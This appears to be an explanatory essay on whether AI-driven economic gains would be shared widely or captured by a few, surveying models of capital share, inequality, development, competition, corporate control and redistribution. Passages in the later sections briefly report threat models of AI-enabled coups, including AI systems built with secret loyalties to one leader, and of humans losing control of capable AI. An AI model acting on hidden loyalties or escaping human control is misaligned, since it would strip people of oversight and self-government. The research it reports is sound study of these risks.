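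Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been complements. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands. When the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and the workers who used them became more valuable. Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Extra capital reduces its owners' share of income if σ is below 1 and increases it if σ is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Robots that can do any job would remove the need for workers to use the extra machines, so owners could keep adding machines without driving down the return on them.

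Income from capital is much more concentrated than income from work. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and at least about 0.9 for share ownership. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. If full automation turned almost all income into returns on capital, Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

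Many families' main asset is their home, and the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property. Trammell and Patel don't expect owning a home to help these families much. A cheap house isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, and the very rich won't compete to buy it. Its value comes mostly from an ageing building and from being near other people, with relatively little from land. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

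Small investors may also miss the fastest growth because it happens before companies sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can pay experts to examine such a company, while a saver with a pension account usually can't buy into it directly. Small differences in return compound, so someone who earns 10% a year for a century will end up with about six times as much as someone who starts with the same fortune and earns 8%.

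Trammell and Patel's argument shows that inequality could become extreme, but not that most people would be poor, because a small stake in a huge economy could still be worth a lot. If the economy grew a hundredfold and almost all income went to shareholders, the 1% of shares that belongs to the poorest half of Americans would bring in about as much as the whole country earns today. The shareholders in that half would be far richer, but many people in it own no shares. In a later note to their essay, Trammell and Patel add that wages might even be very high under full automation.

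People disagree about whether such inequality would matter in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, writes that he would happily accept a thousand times his wealth and an end to ageing even if other people owned galaxies. Patel thinks inequality on that scale would be hard to justify. Mowshowitz does worry that great wealth turns into power, and he points out that people with no capital and no valuable labour would starve unless somebody gave them an income, however cheap goods became.

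### Poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who were short of equipment. Companies that moved factories there could hire cheap labour and make it much more productive with imported machines and methods. In 2021 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that this process stops when machines can replace labour. Robots work as well in a rich country as in a poor one, so a large workforce no longer attracts factories.

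As a first approximation, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay in proportion to the capital per person it started with. A country with a twentieth of America's capital per person would have about a twentieth of its income per person, however fast both economies grew. Minerals and oil could help some countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

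Poor countries could gain a lot even if the relative gap between countries stayed constant, because a country at a twentieth of American income would become rich if America became a hundred times richer. But its people would have to own the capital, and the country would have to save and invest as fast as others do. Its export industries could collapse long before those investments paid off. Most people live in countries that have relied on catching up with richer ones, so an end to catching up would do more to limit how many people gain worldwide than any change in how Americans divide their own income.

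### Must labour's share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that owners' share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. He sees two ways it could. Machines could substitute perfectly for labour throughout the economy, making labour worthless. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing faster than the workforce forever, but people will keep investing only if new machines continue to pay for themselves.

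Rapid progress makes that harder, because machines soon become obsolete. Suppose that AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting. A new machine must earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines the world already has. If returns fall below that, the stock of machines stops growing, perhaps when owners receive 50% to 80% of income. Albrecht's objection is also relevant to Restrepo's model, since Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit and doesn't explain who pays for it.

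A robot that costs $60,000 and does work worth $40,000 a year would easily clear a 33% hurdle, but it is uncertain whether the billionth robot's work would still be worth that much. Albrecht is right that a labour share of exactly zero is an extreme case, but the share could become very small without capital growing for ever. If compute stopped at 10^28 operations per second, Restrepo's formula with the lower brain estimate would put labour's maximum share at about 0.8%.

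In the middle range he describes, workers could do well. If their share fell from 60% to 25% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would still quadruple. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds this combination in a more detailed model, in which labour's share falls whenever σ, here between workers and AI, is above 1, but wages keep rising until σ passes a second, higher threshold. Autor and Kausik (2026) likewise argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, though for any given amount of capital per worker there is a point past which a further fall lowers wages.

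### Would people pay for other people?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that human work will run out. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and only 1% did two centuries later. Food became cheap, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again because people want things from other people. He thinks, for example, that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable.

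In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They paid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one, apparently because anything an AI makes seems easy to reproduce. Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, nursing, hospitality, therapy and crafts as people get richer, since richer households already spend more on services in which a person is part of the attraction. The experiment shows that some buyers value human origin, but not whether billions of people could earn a living from that preference. Imas also says that labour's share of income may well shrink and that the outlook for developing countries is more worrying.

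Trammell answered the general argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how strong it can be. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a model where machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, people still tire of machine-made goods as they get more of them. If the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods (K) rises from 1 to 5 to 10, human services' share of spending rises from about 9% to 52% to 99%. Even a weak preference for human company could therefore keep labour's share high, provided that only human services stay scarce.

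Trammell doubts that they would be. Natural beaches and historical artefacts would be scarce too, and people would keep spending on contests such as lawsuits and wars, where the aim is to have more than the other side. Human services also take time. If machines offered a far better way to spend an evening, some people wouldn't go to a concert even if the tickets were free. Above all, inventors keep finding new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, later generations spent their money on cars and phones.

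The two economists are partly answering different questions. Imas asks which kinds of work would grow as ordinary goods become cheap, while Trammell asks where income would end up. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that advanced AI will do more than make a fixed set of goods cheaper. His case about the final outcome seems stronger the more AI can invent as well as produce. Even if he is wrong, a high labour share wouldn't prove that the gains were shared, because that income could all go to a few famous performers.

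### The tasks machines can't do

Workers do better if machines remain unable to do some essential work. In the economy of calculation and repair, a million units of compute would have raised the wage to 50 if computers could not do repairs. Workers would have been 50 times richer, although total output would have been 10,000 instead of 250,100.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have built a model of the American economy around such tasks, which they call weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that every task is essential, so the scarce ones become bottlenecks, as in the earlier formula for AI research. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output would be multiplied by

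(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. They set σ at 0.3. Suppose that all the work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of the economy's costs. Infinite productivity at this work would raise output by less than a fifth, because everything else would still take as long as before.

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, owners receive all income, as in Restrepo's model, but here growth also explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, machine-made inputs become so abundant that they cost almost nothing, and owners' share of income falls towards zero while the rest goes to the people who do the remaining work. In between, the proportion of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and owners' share settles at about 36%, close to its present level. Jones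 and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as looking after a confused patient through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

These results explain why supplementary work helps so little in Restrepo's model. It stays with people only while they are cheaper than the compute that could replace them. A task can raise wages without limit only if it is both essential and impossible to automate at any price. Most of Jones and Tonetti's examples need ordinary human abilities, which would favour widely shared gains. But their model treats all workers as interchangeable, whereas a redundant accountant would need training before rewiring houses. If only a few people could do the remaining work, the high wages would go to them.

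Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040. Their estimate of past automation relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call their numbers preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to the assumption about weak links. A critic in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

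People might keep the task of checking the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an economy that uses more AI agents without enough human oversight fills up with work that looks useful but isn't. The need for oversight would support the wages of competent checkers until AI became better at checking too. However, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging a single link can be enough to stop the chain. Someone could use AI to attack the financial system years before AI made most people noticeably richer.

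### Whether ownership would last

Restrepo, Trammell and Patel all assume that people will still own the machines. In his newsletter, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still being under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control. If they kept it, he expects ideas about property would change as goods became abundant.

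Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but his main criticism is that the premises leave out the most important dangers. For the conclusion to hold, people would have to survive, keep control of much more capable systems, remain the main owners of capital, and go on respecting one another's property at any scale. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, the best investors would be AIs, and in time they would own almost everything. If it didn't, much of the economy would consist of agents that couldn't trade for themselves.

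If human ownership collapsed, a founder's shares and a teacher's pension would both become worthless, and no group of people, elite or otherwise, would have the gains. The economic models can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because they assume property and competitive markets.

### What decides between shared and narrow gains

The models reach different answers largely because they start from different assumptions. These matter most:

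- Essential work that machines can never do would make wages rise along with output. If there is none, the cost of compute sets the ceiling on pay.
- Any work left to people would spread the gains only if many of them could do it. A market for a few stars, or for rare skills, would create another small elite.
- Even with a fixed ceiling in terms of compute, wages could keep rising if technology made each unit of compute more productive. Scarce land, energy or materials could cancel this benefit by making food and housing expensive.
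- Ownership at the time of the change could fix relative incomes for generations. It matters how many people hold shares, whether they can invest in private companies, and how much capital poor countries have.
- People with neither capital nor valuable labour would depend on taxes and transfers, or on charity.
- All of these presuppose that people stay in control of the machines and that the law still protects what they own.

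## Whether those in control would share the gains

People who own no capital and can't sell their labour would live on whatever others chose, or could be made, to give them. Supporting them need not cost much. The world produces about $110 trillion a year, or nearly $14,000 per person. If output grew a hundredfold, paying everyone on Earth $14,000 a year would take about 1% of it. Governments and owners could therefore end poverty by giving up a small share of output, as long as they kept doing so. Whether they would depends on what they want and on who could still put pressure on them.

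### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from the premise that states and large firms look after ordinary people out of self-interest. People bring in money as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that depends on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that is short of programmers offers them free meals and laundry.

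Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, spending on people no longer brings a return. Firms dismiss their staff. Governments raise their money from companies that own or use AI, and a dollar spent on a school would earn more in a data centre. Without wages, people can't pay for what they need and have nothing to offer in exchange for help. Even a lasting demand for human teachers wouldn't keep schools open, because someone would still need a reason to fund them.

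Drago and Laine think an economy could run without most of its consumers, so the need for customers might not lead firms to share the gains. They accept that markets serve people today because people are both producers and consumers. But owners would still want things, such as territory, security or a colony on Mars, and companies could sell energy, chips and robots to one another.

Drago and Laine draw their evidence from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government funded by oil or minerals has less reason to educate its people. To detect a similar curse from AI, Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas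 oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse will have begun when other governments start to rely on AI for revenue the way these two rely on oil.

The essays cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise tend to enrich themselves.

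Another of Drago and Laine's examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker. They note that it has $24 trillion worth of minerals and that almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they haven't produced any income for a ruling group to keep.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments some reason to prepare their people for other work, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Neither would be true of an economy that AI could run by itself.

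A state can support people who bring it no revenue if they have some other influence over it, so the financial half of the argument can't settle the matter. Rich democracies already spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old. It is less clear whether people would keep such influence once nobody needed them to work, fight or govern.

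### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that those in control might not share the gains. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well today, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without people's work and cooperation. A tax office needs clerks, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

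As AI replaced workers, people would gradually lose the influence they have because institutions need their labor. Their deliberate control through spending and voting would then weaken too, since people need an income to spend and officials have to carry out election results. Where markets or governments already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems would pursue those rewards more efficiently than humans do. Losses in one area would also lead to losses in others. For example, companies that grew rich without human workers could buy political influence and use it to change the rules that workers and consumers rely on. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose the ability to influence its own future this way, even if nobody planned it and no machine rebelled.

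Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police refused to fire on a crowd. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used robots as police would not face that danger. It could keep holding elections but increasingly ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues also see a risk in redistribution itself, because people who live on state payments have more to lose by opposing the state.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technical progress. That combination needs defending, because a slow decline gives people time to react. Voters who lose their jobs before one election can still vote in the next, while the police are still human. But each step may look harmless or profitable at the time. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to support its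 citizens could fall behind one that didn't.

### A small group taking power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country have always needed many helpers, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a head of state or of a company might need hardly anyone. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader instead of the law, if their makers have built in a secret loyalty, or if only a few people have access to the strongest ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend clear rules on use, independent audits, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so they can check one another.

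Rulers who seize power in a coup may treat everyone else well or badly. Sultan Qaboos of Oman overthrew his father in 1970, and Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea overthrew his uncle in 1979, but only Qaboos built clinics. Eibl and Hertog's explanation suggests that fear of revolt made the difference, and rulers who took power with AI might have no revolt to fear.

The economist Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, considers a seizure of power by a few extremely rich people more realistic than AI agents turning on their makers. Writing in Mint in 2026, he proposes a special tax on the largest fortunes, with the money going to people below a certain income. The tax would help the poor and make the rich less powerful. But it would have to come early, because once the rich were more powerful than governments, they could refuse to pay it.

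### Votes and crowds

Drago and Laine think countries can escape the curse, and they give Norway as an example. It has put its oil income into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and has some of the world's highest living standards. They cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

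This finding is most encouraging for citizens of countries that are already democracies. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, is a democracy, but China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba make their models, is not. Drago and Laine also doubt that many countries are as well governed as Norway was. Norwegians kept their jobs, paid taxes and staffed their own government while the oil money came in, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether voters can keep a share of wealth they have no part in producing.

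People without a vote can still protest, strike or revolt, as the rulers of Oman knew. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. The rulers would still gain by neglecting people, they could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt hopeless. Strikes would become ineffective even sooner, since they only work if the employer needs the strikers.

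Voting and mass protest both seem most effective before machines can do everything. People could use that period to pass laws and build institutions that would be hard to undo later. Waiting until wages had collapsed would be risky, even though support for sharing the gains might then be much wider.

### Competition between AI companies

If AI companies had to compete hard enough, they might have no large profits to share, because their customers would already have received the gains as low prices. Many legal scholars doubt that competition will last. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the industry are already monopolies or close to it. Narechania thinks that AI resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering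 one more question costs very little, and a company with more users collects more data to improve its model.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that this applies only to the race to build the best model. Because each improvement in ability takes far more computing than the last, a model nearly as good as the best costs a fraction as much. Better methods also halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. They compare this to a railway whose tracks a rival could lay for half the price eight months later. They also think user data no longer matters much, since developers now improve models largely by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers.

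Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which the world economy grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045, about six times its present size. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it and take in $10 trillion each. Competition cuts their profit margins to 1%, roughly what American grocery shops earn, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Together they would keep about $1 of every $1,700 the world produced. Goldstein and Salib think such a world might be more equal than today's, because AI's investors would get poor returns while society received most of the benefit.

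They acknowledge that the benefit might not reach ordinary people, because a company with little competition elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a maker of chips or of the machines that print them, could take the profits instead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) similarly argues that many rival models may run on the same few companies' chips and clouds, so people can have a wide choice of cheap services while a small group makes the decisions and collects the returns. *To unleash AI innovation stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their models to start-ups they also compete with, and could favour their own products through price or speed.

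The scenario is also far from a singularity, since people or other companies still do most of the work. If machines did all of it, cheap models alone wouldn't spread the income. In Restrepo's model, the money goes to the owners of compute, regardless of who wrote the software. Competition can even discourage sharing, because a company with a 1% margin has little to give away and may lose customers to a rival that shares less.

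### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two special shares in the company's control structure. One belongs to Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets it appoint a majority of the board. The founders will also each own about 3.2% of the ordinary shares, which brings their combined vote on general matters to about 61%. Public investors therefore cannot outvote them on these matters, even by buying most of the remaining shares.

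Anthropic's trust exists to protect the company's stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace the directors who could. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, board members will serve overlapping three-year terms. Overlapping terms make a hostile takeover slower and harder.

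Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The directors may turn down profitable business for the public's benefit, and the company warns investors in the filing that they might. But the law doesn't require them to give anyone money. If the directors fail to balance these interests, shareholders with large enough holdings can sue, but the people the company is meant to benefit cannot.

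The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. At the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge would be worth at most about $270 billion. Divided equally, that would be a single payment of about $34 to each person alive, or about $340 each if it went only to the poorest tenth.

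OpenAI has a different structure, adopted in a reorganisation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the board members of the business, OpenAI Group, which is also a public benefit corporation. At the time of the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. These proportions have probably changed, because investors have put in a great deal of money since then.

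The reorganisation also ended OpenAI's limit on how much its investors could earn. Anything above the limit would have gone to the non-profit, which would have received nearly all the money if AI had made OpenAI extremely profitable. The non-profit now owns an ordinary stake, along with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It could still become one of the richest charities in history. But the promise to share extreme profits ended before OpenAI had made any, and the public had no vote on the change.

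At both companies, people with a declared public mission can overrule ordinary investors, so they could share the gains where a normal company's shareholders might have blocked it. The decision still rests with a few dozen people at most, and with their successors.

### Ways to share

The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Trials have generally found that such payments improve well-being and reduce work only slightly, but no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. A government could pay for it by taxing capital, compute, land, energy, spending or the use of AI.

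*Universal basic capital* would give everyone an equal stake in large companies, perhaps through a public fund, instead of a payment. People would receive the income from their stakes. Norway's fund already owns shares on behalf of its citizens, though it supports the government's budget instead of sending people cheques. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood add that such stakes would work as insurance, because they would be worth a lot if AI made workers redundant, and people would still have their wages if it didn't.

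Companies could also commit in advance to sharing their gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a legal promise to give away part of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of world output. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely might agree because the promise costs it little today. But the promise would produce nothing in Goldstein and Salib's future, where each company's profits are about 0.015% of world output. It would pay out only if one company pulled far ahead of the others, and a company that powerful might be hard to hold to the promise in court.

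### Which policies would work

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare most of these proposals in a single model. They write output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human thinking, and AI is software. Physical capital and thinking are complements, since a machine needs something to direct it. G describes how human thinking and software combine, and it differs between their three main scenarios.

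When AI is only a tool, every important task still needs some human thinking, which becomes the bottleneck. The owners of AI software take a growing share of income at first, but their share later falls towards zero, and inequality drifts back towards its earlier level. The long-run outcome is the same in the scenario where AI fully automates some important tasks but not others, although output rises much more and inequality may stay high for longer.

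In Growiec and colleagues' model, as in Restrepo's, labour's share of income falls to zero under full automation. Software's share also falls to zero, because computers are scarce but anyone can copy a program onto all of them. Growiec and colleagues thus agree with Goldstein and Salib that software could end up earning very little, but in the Growiec model this does not lead to equality, because all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other equipment.

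Suppose that in that world average income is 100, one person owns no capital and earns nothing, and another owns ten times the average and earns 1,000. A 40% tax on capital income, shared equally among everyone, would give the first person 40 and leave the second with 640, shrinking the gap between them from 1,000 to 600. Moving 40% of all capital into a fund that everyone owns equally would produce the same incomes.

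The table compares the long-run results of each policy with those of doing nothing. Every policy except universal basic capital uses its revenue to pay everyone the same amount. The direction of the results is the same in all three scenarios.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | People must not be able to sell their stakes |
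| Tax on capital or compute | Unchanged | Falls | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Unchanged | Falls | Governments have to monitor construction closely |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Falls somewhat | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Falls somewhat | Poorer people spend more of their income |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged | Software's share of income disappears |

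Several economists have proposed a "token tax", a charge on each small unit of text that a model processes. Growiec and colleagues find that it could reduce inequality for a while, perhaps more than a tax on capital would, because so few people own AI companies. The tax then fades away along with the income it taxes. A consumption tax may also work better during the transition than after it. Korinek and Lockwood favour one while wages are shrinking, because it doesn't discourage investment. However, it would miss any output that machines used for purposes other than human consumption.

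Shared ownership and a capital tax produce the same incomes at first, but those incomes may later diverge. A person's stake in a fund grows with the economy automatically, whereas a government has to keep raising a cash payment to match that growth. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for smaller increases. If the economy grew by 10% a year and the payment by 2%, the payment would fall from 40% of average income to about 4% in thirty years. Recipients would still be able to buy 80% more than at the start, so they might not notice how far they had fallen behind the average.

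Owners can try to avoid any of these taxes on capital by leaving the country. Permits make avoidance harder because a company pays before it builds anything. Another suggestion is to base a company's contribution on its sales in a country, wherever it keeps its machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one country could tax AI revenue effectively without agreement from others.

The model shows whether each policy would raise or lower inequality, but not how large a tax a country would need or how well people would live. It also assumes that a government wants to share and can collect the money, which Drago and Laine dispute. Growiec and colleagues briefly consider AI systems that come to own a growing share of the capital. Inequality among humans may then fall, because even the richest are losing their place in the economy. So low inequality wouldn't necessarily mean that most people had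 gained.

### What OpenAI has promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (June 8, 2026). They reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains. OpenAI has three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while working to have the gains widely shared, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

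Altman and Pachocki give a date only for the automated researcher. They expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates, but they don't specify a sum, a percentage or a deadline, or whether people would receive cash, shares or cheaper services. The plan gives nobody a claim they could enforce in court. It commits OpenAI to less than its old limit on investors' returns did, because that limit specified where the extra money would go.

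Free access to a personal AGI is the most concrete offer and could be very valuable. It might help someone understand a medical bill, start a business or learn a trade, all of which Altman and Pachocki mention. Whether it would provide an income is much less certain. If machines can do all work, an assistant's earnings would depend on how much compute it can use, and a person with one free assistant would be competing with companies that run millions of them. OpenAI could also change or withdraw the service. By contrast, a permanent right to an equal share of OpenAI's compute would be close to universal basic capital.

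Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI doesn't want to automate everything. They expect people to keep an important role in "deciding what is worth doing". That may well be true of people as customers and voters, but Altman and Pachocki don't explain who would pay people to do it.

### People in other countries

The United States has about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population. If it taxed its AI companies and data centres heavily and shared the money among its citizens, they could all benefit, but nothing would change for the more than seven and a half billion people elsewhere. Other rich countries with their own chips or data centres might do the same, but most people live in countries with little of either.

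Growiec and colleagues examine what happens in a country behind the technological frontier, where foreigners own much of the capital and the AI, so profits go abroad. Inequality within the country may look lower because the richest owners live elsewhere, but the country has less income and less to redistribute. A sales tax would give its government some revenue, but such a tax would raise the least in the poorest countries, because people there buy less.

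People in such countries have even less leverage than redundant workers in rich ones. They can't vote in the countries that collect the money, and the governments there don't need to fear their protests. The record of foreign aid is not very encouraging either. The United Nations has asked rich countries since 1970 to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but by the OECD's count they spent 0.33% in 2024.

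Yet if rich economies grew a hundredfold and still gave 0.33% of national income in aid, they would give about $21 trillion a year, or roughly $3,000 for each person in the rest of the world. For a family of five in one of the poorest countries, $15,000 a year would change almost every part of life. The family would receive it only as long as voters or owners in other countries were willing to send it.

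## How earlier technologies reached the majority

Electricity, telephones and motor vehicles began as luxuries and now reach most of humanity. Companies learned to sell them at prices ordinary people could pay, and where companies were reluctant to, governments sometimes intervened. If AI followed the same course, most people would have to wait for it, but they wouldn't depend on the generosity of the people it made rich. Economic historians have measured how long earlier generations waited and how much they eventually got.

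### Arrival and depth of use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than old ones, and Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, reported that this acceleration began long before digital technology. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%.

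Records seldom give the date on which a technology arrived in a country, so the economists inferred it from the way use grew afterwards. A simplified version of the equation is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses, τ (tau) is the year of invention, and D is the delay before arrival. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1910 and another in 1940. Between 1950 and 1960, the logarithm in the last term grows by 0.22 in the first country and by 0.69 in the second. A curve that still bends sharply is therefore a sign of recent arrival.

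The constant a moves the whole curve up or down and captures how deeply a country uses a technology after adopting it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates the adoption delay and depth of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average delay was 42 years. Depth of use in the average country was 47% of the level in 17 rich countries, which the paper calls Western although they include Japan. This gap remains after adjusting for the effect of income on demand, so it isn't only because poorer countries buy less of everything.

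| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years | Depth of use in the average country (Western level = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 63% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

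Arrival times in Western countries and the rest of the world have converged. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For one invented in 1980, the delays are about 11 and 14 years. But gaps in how intensively countries use a technology have widened. Relative to the West, the rest of the world used a technology about 40% less intensively than one invented a century earlier. Individual technologies don't follow this trend closely, and the table shows a wider gap for cars than for computers. Still, the internet arrived faster than anything else on the list but was used no more intensively than the average technology.

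A technology counts as having arrived in a country once the first ministry or bank there uses it, even if most people notice nothing. Depth of use is closer to what changes people's lives, and it seems to have affected their incomes too. Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the version published in 2018, Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the widening of this gap in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and its widening in the twentieth to shallow use. So even if AI reached every country at the same time, it could still make the world more unequal if some countries used it much less than others.

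The averages also make technology in general look more successful than it is. Comin and Mestieri needed data from both rich and poor countries, so they chose major technologies that had spread widely. They didn't include supersonic passenger travel, for example. Concorde carried paying passengers, almost all of them well off, for 27 years before it stopped flying. The studies show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

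### Electricity on American farms

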